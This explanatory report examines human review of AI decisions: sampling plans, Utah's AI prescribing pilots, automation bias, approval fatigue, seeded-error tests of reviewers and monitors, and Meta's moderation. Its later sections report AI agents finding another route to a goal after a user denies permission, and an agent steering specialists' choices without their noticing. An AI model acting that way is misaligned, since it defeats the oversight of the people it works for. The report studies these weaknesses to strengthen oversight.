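In the last row, reviewers report errors in only 0.68% of the cases they check. Runs of 100 cases with no reported error are therefore common, and the plan reduces checking to 18%. That is less checking than there would be with a perfect reviewer and a model that made a fifth as many errors. Almost all of the errors get through. The plan reduces checking whether the model is good or the reviewer is inattentive, because both lead to few reported errors. It also takes much longer to react, since the model makes an average of about 74 errors during sampling before anyone reports one.

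False rejections have the opposite effect. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound proposals, the plan will still require checks on 95% of cases even if the model never makes a mistake. A second person can prevent this by confirming each reported error before full checking restarts.

Manufacturers have a method for the first problem. The continuous sampling standard from ASTM (2021), a technical standards body, defines "checking inspection" as sampling items that inspectors have already fully checked, to find out how effective those inspectors are. This is done at the plan's sampling rate or a higher one. An organisation reviewing AI decisions could have a second reviewer recheck some approved cases, or plant known errors to measure d directly. Without one of these checks, a long run with no errors found is weak evidence for reducing review.

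### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a gradual reduction of review in medicine. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by physicians. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company lasts 12 months from launch and is not an endorsement of the technology.

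ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving an escalation or side effect. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

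Only the first stage is an approval gate. The second is after-the-fact review, which can still shorten the time a patient spends on the wrong treatment.

Even perfect results in these stages would leave considerable uncertainty. If doctors found no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% after 500 cases without errors. The pilot allows some disagreement, and with 5 disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate could be about 10%. With 25 in 500, it could be about 7%. The adverse-event condition has the same weakness, because a serious reaction that affects one patient in 500 would probably not appear among the first 100.

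Agreement is also different from accuracy. Two dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient, so some disagreements are not errors. Automation bias may also lead doctors to agree with a wrong choice. Having two doctors helps, because if each independently catches 80% of errors, together they miss only 4%. But they probably rely on the same photographs and questionnaire, so they may miss the same errors.

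A limit of 3% on the error rate may be good enough for acne. Suppose that a doctor's review costs $5, a wrong prescription costs the patient $200 in discomfort and delay, and d, f and B are the same as in the earlier examples. Approval in advance is then worth its cost only if the error rate is above about 3.2%, so a first stage with no errors in 100 cases would just justify ending it, but one with 5 errors would not. The company chose acne because it is "well understood, low risk", and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying that anything other than a topical treatment goes to a clinician. Fadul also says that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases would be much stronger evidence than the first 100 patients if doctors had judged them and found very few errors, and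 if they resembled the cases of patients who now use the app.

Two other Utah pilots, Legion's and Doctronic's, cover only renewals and follow a similar pattern. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company.

| Pilot | Approval before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement needed to advance |
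|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla: new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% each month | 95% |
| Doctronic: renewals of 192 drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | Measured, but with no stated figure |
| Legion: renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |

The Doctronic pilot shows how little evidence there can be about each kind of case when there are many kinds. With 192 drugs, the first 250 patients average between one and two per drug. Common drugs will have more, and rare ones may have none before the AI starts to renew them alone. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a stricter rule, in which a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total.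 The stricter rule would be better because finding no errors in 250 renewals in a class would put that class's error rate below about 1.2%.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, counts the planned reviews among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But in April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. The board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Agreement rates might not reveal this harm, because a reviewer may agree that a renewal follows the guidelines even when a full appointment would have led to a different drug. The head of the state's AI office told KSL that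 members of the board had helped develop the acne pilot.

After about three months, every Doctronic request still needed a clinician's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated its disagreements with clinicians by medical risk, with none above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are useful because one missed drug interaction matters more than ten disagreements about the length of a renewal.

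The conditions that ABC News reports all concern moving to the next stage. Dodge's plan also has a rule for returning to more review. The acne pilot may need such a rule most in its third stage, which could last about nine months of the year. With a 10% sample, the AI would issue an average of ten wrong prescriptions before a perfect reviewer saw one, and up to a month could pass before anyone looked at the sample. Reports of side effects and the weekly check-ins that KSL describes may reveal some problems sooner.

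### Relaxing approval and restoring it

Researchers now broadly support giving AI systems more independence only as they prove reliable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents says that organisations can relax approval requirements if agents "demonstrate reliability", making greater autonomy "earned rather than granted by default". It advises developers to base these changes on performance data instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance, and organisations that use agents to match oversight to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

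The principle gives no figure for how much reliability is enough. That depends on the threshold for review, so the same record can justify ending human approval for calendar changes but not for bank transfers. The Consensus also warns about approval fatigue, which can produce a spotless record because tired reviewers miss errors. An organisation therefore needs evidence about the reviewers as well as the model before it reduces review.

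People also relax approval informally. The Consensus cites research by Anthropic in which experienced users of AI agents used automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupted the agents more often. Live monitoring may replace some of the protection of an approval gate, but only for actions that someone can stop in time.

A record of reliability applies to a particular model doing a particular kind of work. When either changes, the old results may no longer hold, so full review should resume until the model has built up a new record.

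**A new model version or setting** is the clearest reason to measure the model again. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Fable's score for single answers rose from 85.7% in version 5.1 to 93.4% in version 5.2. On their strictest measure, its score on spatial tasks more than doubled, while its score on reasoning and language hardly changed. An update can also make a model worse at some tasks while improving its average. Settings matter just as much. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strictest measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only about three points for images. If a company lowered this setting to save money, the model's name would stay the same.

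The model may also change without the company choosing to change it. During the same study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Organisations should record which version produced each decision and treat an unexpected change as a new model. Giving the model new instructions or tools can have similar effects.

Testing can shorten the return to full review. An organisation can keep several thousand past cases with known answers and run each new version of the model on them before it goes live. Meta describes running a similar test before it automates moderation work. The organisation needs to add new cases regularly, because a model that does well on last year's posts may do badly on this week's.

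**New kinds of case** have no track record. Nolla's pilot accepts only adults, but Fadul hopes the system may one day treat patients from the age of 13. Good results in adults would not show that the AI can recognise when a teenager needs different treatment. Everyone who signed Nolla's agreement must approve any change to the plan in writing, so the state could require a new first stage. Less obvious changes, such as a new slang term or phone camera, come unannounced. A company can watch for them by tracking changes in the incoming cases, the model's confidence and the reviewers' rejections.

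A change in the rules has the same effect. If a platform redefines harassment, a decision that was right last week may be wrong today, even though the model and the posts haven't changed.

A serious error should restore full review even if the overall error rate is still low. One fatal drug interaction in 5,000 renewals is an error rate of only 0.02%, but it may reveal a fault that affects every patient who takes the same two drugs. Reviewers should check all similar cases, including past decisions that can still be reversed, until someone has found the cause. Minor errors don't need the same response. A newsroom that returned to full review after every misplaced comma would waste effort and never be able to reduce review. It could restart the count only for errors above a chosen level of severity, and respond to the rest when they exceed an agreed rate.

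A team that checks 10% of cases needs about ten times as many hours to restore full review, and the reviewers may have moved to other work or lost practice. The organisation can limit the extra work by restoring review only for the affected kind of case, or by returning to an earlier model version whose record still applies. If it can do neither, the cases reviewers can't get to will have to wait, and managers should decide in advance how long those cases can wait.

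## What the human reviewer adds and misses

Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors (d = 0.6) leaves 20 uncorrected. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 5% of the 950 right answers (f = 0.05), that adds about 48 new errors, for a total of about 68, compared with 50 without the reviewer.

Review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which requires

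d / f > (1 − p) / p

If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a right one, but the reviewer in the example is only 12 times as likely. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the ratio has to be above 99. Under the threshold formula, a reviewer below the required ratio can still be worth having if a missed error does far more harm than a false rejection. False rejections also do less harm if someone rechecks the case before the decision is final.

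### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on how well people work with AI. In over 95% of the human-AI systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does at an approval gate.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

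g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average score of people working with AI, M₂ is the average score they are compared with, and s is the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary. J corrects for small samples and is slightly below 1. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.27 means that people working with AI scored about 2.7 points lower on average.

People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64). But they usually did worse than either the person or the AI would have done alone, whichever was better:

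| Experiments | g, compared with the better of human or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19, not statistically significant |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 |

The figure for creation tasks rests on only 34 results, so the gain could be due to chance.

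The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. They would have got about this result by overturning 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. To improve on an AI that is wrong 27% of the time, people have to overturn its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate of its right ones, and here the rate would have been only twice as high. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

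This complicates the design of an approval step, because organisations often automate a task once the model does it better than their staff. The reviewer's accuracy without the AI is therefore worth measuring before the approval step is introduced.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means that a random score from the better performer would beat a random score from the combination about 60% of the time. Only 171 results could be used for the comparison with the better performer, because most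 experiments didn't test the AI alone.

Dividing the work between the AI and the reviewer may help. An insurer could have AI extract the dates and diagnosis codes from a claim and have a doctor judge whether the treatment was necessary, instead of asking the doctor to approve the AI's complete decision. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22) but could easily have been chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results, both against humans alone and against whichever of the human or AI did better alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

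Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular application. The 2026 analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, and its AI agents may have missed studies or misread numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. According to the 2024 paper, the arrangements researchers choose to test may also not resemble those used at work.

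Most of these experiments measured average performance, which also limits what they can show about approval gates. A gate on bank transfers might slow down or spoil many ordinary payments and still be worthwhile if it stops one disastrous payment a year.

### A planted command that most people approved

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic that comes closer to a real gate. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it took many kinds of action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring.

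Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. "Auto mode", which uses a model to block risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. It missed 116, of which testers refused only 6, or about 5%. Using both checks on every command would have stopped 89.6% of them, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person reviewing commands after the automatic check would add almost nothing unless they paid more attention than these testers did. They might, since they would see far fewer prompts.

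The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Ordinary users also accept 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. Many users have also reduced the number of requests they get. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

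There are good reasons for caution about these results. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command and may not have known what a normal one would look like. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. The article also gives no false rejection rate for the testers or auto mode, and a check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands could still be a nuisance if it blocks many safe ones.

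Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the automatic check is better than constantly asking people, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

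Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers rely on, themselves. This advice is consistent with the test only if such reviews are very different from answering routine prompts. A developer who knows the system well and approves three production changes a week may catch far more than someone clicking through a sixtieth prompt, but the study did not measure this.

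### Automation bias

A reviewer who sees the model's proposal first may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied it with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that "the AI" had supposedly taken from it. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. The analysis covered the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants judged about two-thirds of these seven correctly, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure.

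Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants, including fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66%). Making rejection take more work therefore lowered both d and f. Where missed errors are the main danger, the lower f would not make up for the lower d.

Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. A larger bonus might have worked, but participants may already have been trying as hard as they could.

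Some errors were too difficult for participants. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. A short version of those rules was at the bottom of every screen.

Experts can be swayed too, often without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Four of the choices they faced had two defensible options, such as two statistical methods. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices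 afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The 86% measures how little the specialists' own judgement affected the result. It is not a rate of missed errors, because both options were reasonable and following the agent was not a mistake. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite the trial as a reason to doubt that formal human approval guarantees a human decision. The trial was small. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

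The agent's opinion about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But the four earlier choices largely determined the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, knowing only which options the agent had favoured was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would therefore have been reviewing a decision that the agent had already largely made.

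### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when someone must approve many mostly harmless requests. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits this pattern. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported becoming less careful the longer they used an agent. They clicked through prompts they recognised and sometimes skipped review to meet deadlines. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines rather than growing trust, and a designer who treats it as evidence of what users want could remove the approval step for the wrong reason.

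People can also respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off, which removes the protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without a prompt, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt lacked information the user needed.

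Even before AI agents, people often approved requests without considering them carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Because errors are rare, reviewers may also miss a larger share of them. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

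Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, even if they are no worse at telling a target from clutter. Suppose a reviewer with d = 0.9 and f = 0.05 starts to demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything, so that f falls to 0.005. If d′, a measure that combines d and f, stays the same, d falls to about 0.64.

Suppose this reviewer checks 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong:

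| Reviewer | Errors missed | Right proposals rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readier to reject (d = 0.9, f = 0.05) | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| More reluctant (d = 0.64, f = 0.005) | 36 | about 50 | about 86 |

The reviewer who is more reluctant to reject makes far fewer mistakes in total, which is better if every mistake is equally bad. But if a missed error costs $2,000 and a false rejection costs $1, that reluctance more than triples the total cost. A manager who praises reviewers for rarely being wrong may be encouraging them to miss the most expensive errors.

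A reviewer's detection rate can fall when the model improves. Suppose the model's error rate drops from 5% to 1%, and the reviewer's detection rate drops from 80% to 50% as a result. The number of errors that get through falls from 10 to 5 per 1,000 cases, but the reviewer now catches only 5 errors instead of 40, for the same pay. An organisation that keeps using the old detection rate would overestimate the value of the review.

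In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) cite decades of automation research, including studies of drivers who must take over from self-driving systems. People who supervise a competent machine tend to become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex.

### Asking for fewer, larger decisions

If too many prompts cause fatigue, an obvious remedy is to ask less often and about bigger decisions. It is encouraging that users rejected 39% of plans, but they may have done so because they had changed their mind or wanted something done differently. Nobody knows how often they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

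A **sandbox**, an isolated environment in which an agent can do little damage, can spare the reviewer many small decisions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A session with 50 prompts would then have about 8. If one of the 50 was dangerous and remains among the 8, the share of dangerous prompts rises from 2% to 12.5%, which should make the dangerous one easier to notice. This works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

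Asking people to review fewer actions doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some users wrote standing rules about what an agent could do, and the agent asked for approval only where those rules required it. These users saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 and 15 had run automatically. The design blocked less overreach than ordinary human approval did. The comparison is imperfect because users who wrote rules saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

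Reviewing larger decisions also helps with a problem that approving single actions can't solve. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to one file or command, but if they objected to the agent's goal, the agent may reach it by a different route. Someone who reviews the plan can reject the goal itself, although they would still need some check that the agent keeps to the plan.

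### Judging before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the model's answer can't base that first decision on it. Research on prices shows why this might help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts how researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it.

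Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's view may still be swayed by it. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent then favoured the other side than if it agreed with them. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument can be reasonable, but the argument these specialists heard was chosen by coin flip.

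The trial was not designed to test this remedy, so it doesn't show how much deciding first would help at an approval gate. One sensible version would record the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the model to a second person, instead of letting the first reviewer defer to the model. The record would show how often reviewers change their answers to match the model's.

Having the reviewer do the task takes more time than having them check a proposal, so it suits a small number of serious decisions or a random sample of a larger set. It is impractical when the proposal is the work itself, such as a 2,000-word draft or a large change to a program.

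### Showing evidence and consequences

Approval prompts often describe an action without saying what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". Approving this routine-looking command runs whatever code is in that file. A better prompt would list the files the command is about to change or delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could recover from the action. For agents in finance, Hsu and colleagues require that the approver see the specific resource an action will affect.

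Even this may not be enough if the danger comes from several actions together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. An agent might copy customer records into a folder in the morning and share the folder with a supplier in the afternoon. Each action looks harmless on its own, so the second approval prompt would have to mention the records for the reviewer to see the danger.

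The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, AI explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 one, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation, but this finding was also exploratory. It may matter whether the reviewer is given evidence or an argument. A list of the files to be deleted is evidence, and it helps a reviewer whether the proposal is good or bad. An explanation is usually an argument for accepting the proposal, and the specialists who repeated the agent's arguments had heard only one side.

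Information also helps only if the reviewer uses it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, most people missed the errors that depended on the rules, even though the rules were on every screen. Training reviewers, or choosing ones who already know the subject, may lead to more of these errors being caught than improving the screen would.

### Rotating and choosing reviewers

The main reason to rotate reviewers, by having them swap places or take breaks after a set time, is that their attention may decline during a session. But if rotation had kept every tester in Anthropic's study as alert as testers were early in a session, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Rotation also can't give reviewers knowledge they never had or remove a habit that the next reviewer shares.

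An organisation can also choose its reviewers. Since sceptics caught more errors in the emissions experiment, a team consisting only of people who like AI may be a poor choice. Hiring only sceptics would also have a drawback, because they rejected more correct figures. Measuring each reviewer's d and f directly would be safer than relying on a questionnaire about attitudes.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

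A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Whoever places it also makes sure it can't take effect. Anthropic's test gave each tester one seeded error. Pistillo and colleagues mention two older examples from the United States. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results are already known to those checking the laboratories.

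The number of seeded errors limits how precise the result can be. If reviewers catch a share d of m seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / m)

If a reviewer catches 80% of seeded errors (d = 0.8), the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 20 seeded errors and 8 points with 100. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day, two of them seeded, would need 50 working days to reach 100. Managers who want an answer sooner can pool the results of several reviewers, but then they won't know who is missing the errors.

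Seeded errors also have to resemble the model's real mistakes. Going by the emissions experiment, a test using only mistyped figures would put d at about 0.82. If half of the real errors came from misapplying the rules, the actual d would be only about 0.57. The best source of realistic errors is the model's past mistakes, with any giveaway details changed.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, because reviewers who suspect a test may look harder than usual. Planting only a few errors, at irregular times, makes them harder to recognise as tests. Suspicion can also be useful, because a reviewer who knows that some errors are always present has a reason to keep looking. Planting also makes errors less rare, and in Wolfe's later experiments people found more rare targets after short bursts of frequent ones with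 feedback.

Giving seeded errors straight to reviewers tests only the reviewers. If an automatic monitor decides which cases people see, testing the whole process requires adding the errors before the monitor. If the monitor passes on only half the errors and reviewers catch 90% of those, the whole process catches 45%. The gap can be much larger. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its own agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of these after further automatic filtering. They propose that leading AI companies report the share of seeded flaws that get past both monitors and people. Outside testers have examined some of the companies' monitors in this way, but nobody had published a similar test of the human reviewers behind them.

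The test should also include some correct but unusual proposals to measure f. Analysts need to exclude all seeded cases when they estimate the model's own error rate.

### Records that show whether a gate works

Many approval gates already produce records that can reveal a failing reviewer. Hsu and colleagues recommend looking at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and how many planted errors they catch.

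| Record | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | Many approvals come faster than anyone could read the case | A reviewer may have the case open without reading it |
| Edit rate | Reviewers never change anything | The edits may be cosmetic |
| Rejection rate | It is near zero, or falls during a shift | A very good model leaves little to reject |
| Seeded errors caught | The share is low or falling | The errors may be too easy, or reviewers may recognise them |

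Review time is most useful for showing that no real review took place, as with Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim, and less useful for telling good reviewers from mediocre ones. In the emissions experiment, time taken had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, though slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

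Edit and rejection rates depend on the screen's design as well as on the reviewer. If rejecting a proposal means filling in a form, some reviewers will approve proposals they would otherwise have rejected. Comparing the rates before and after a change to the screen can reveal this effect.

Review times, edit rates and rejection rates work best alongside seeded-error results. Two reviewers might both take about 40 seconds per case, edit 5% of proposals and reject 2%, while one catches 17 of 20 seeded errors and the other catches 6. Only the seeded errors reveal this difference, which is too large to plausibly be chance. The other records cover every case and take almost no effort to collect, so they can show a sudden change long before enough seeded errors have accumulated to detect it.

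Hsu and colleagues would let an organisation claim that a person approves every material action only if its logs show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what they see. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the system counts instead as an agent that handles whole tasks and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard, even if its settings still require a click for every action. A bank whose staff approve loan files without reading them could not count their approval as a safeguard.

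## Content moderation

Large social media platforms rarely wait for a person to approve a removal. Software removes most of the posts that break the rules. People write those rules, check samples of the software's decisions, hear appeals and handle the most serious cases. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began moving much of its remaining human review to language models. The company and some of its staff disagree about whether moderation has improved.

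### From detection to appeal

Suppose a user in Slovakia posts a photograph of an injured protester lying beside the banner of an extremist group. A classifier, a model trained to recognise one kind of rule-breaking, scores the photograph as soon as it arrives. Other users may also report it, as may "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in illegal content whose reports EU platforms must prioritise.

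If the score is high enough, software removes the post within seconds, before anyone checks whether the classifier misread the photograph. If the score is in the middle, the post goes to a human reviewer or, increasingly, to a language model.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons for restricting their content and to send a copy to a public database. The user can then complain to the platform. If that fails, an independent dispute settlement body can examine the case, although its decisions do not bind the platform.

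The person who handles the complaint may therefore be the first to look carefully at the photograph. They may recognize it as news reporting and restore it, but perhaps two days later, when the protest is no longer news.

### Why people do not approve every removal

Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content each quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). To review 200 billion pieces a quarter at ten seconds each, Meta would need about a million reviewers on duty every day, each reviewing for six hours.

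Approving only the removals would take much less work. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Reviewing them would take about 4,800 people on duty every day at 30 seconds each, or about 48,000 at five minutes each. These figures cover only the EU. The platforms could probably afford to have people glance at each decision, as Cigna's doctors did with their denials, but not read it carefully.

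Requiring human approval before removal would leave rule-breaking posts online while they wait for review. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. If Facebook held 100 typical removals for approval, about 91 posts that broke the rules would stay up longer so that a reviewer could try to catch the nine or so mistaken removals. Hiding the posts in the meantime would avoid this, but the human review would then come after the removal had taken effect.

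The delay can matter more than the reviewer's wages. Suppose a 30-second review costs 25 cents, the reviewer has d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, and wrongly keeping a rule-breaking post does $1 of harm. If 9% of removals are wrong, then by the earlier formula, approval is worth its cost when a wrongful removal does more than about $4 of harm. If each rule-breaking post also does 50 cents of harm while it waits for review, the threshold rises to about $10. Approval might therefore make sense for a small business's main advertisement, but not for an ordinary comment, and waiting for it would be dangerous when a threat or scam is spreading quickly.

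Platforms use people for work that affects many decisions and for single decisions that matter a great deal. A policy team can affect millions of posts by changing the rule on photographs of injured people. Auditors review a sample of removals to estimate how many were right. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says two people may label the same post, with a third breaking any tie. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says the company measures precision separately for each policy area before it counts wrongful removals, because it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement.

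How these results sound depends heavily on the denominator. Meta wrote in its first report of 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Because nearly all content stays up, 9% of removals could still be wrong. The number of mistakes could also be very large, since 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

### Meta's change in 2026

On 19 March, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors that had supplied moderators. As described earlier, Meta promised that people would still make the final decisions on appeals of disabled accounts and on reports to law enforcement.

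Meta reported that, in early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which its review teams had caught. Meta also described an account takeover that AI recognised from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a person. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Meta said it would deploy each system only after that system had consistently beaten the existing methods in tests.

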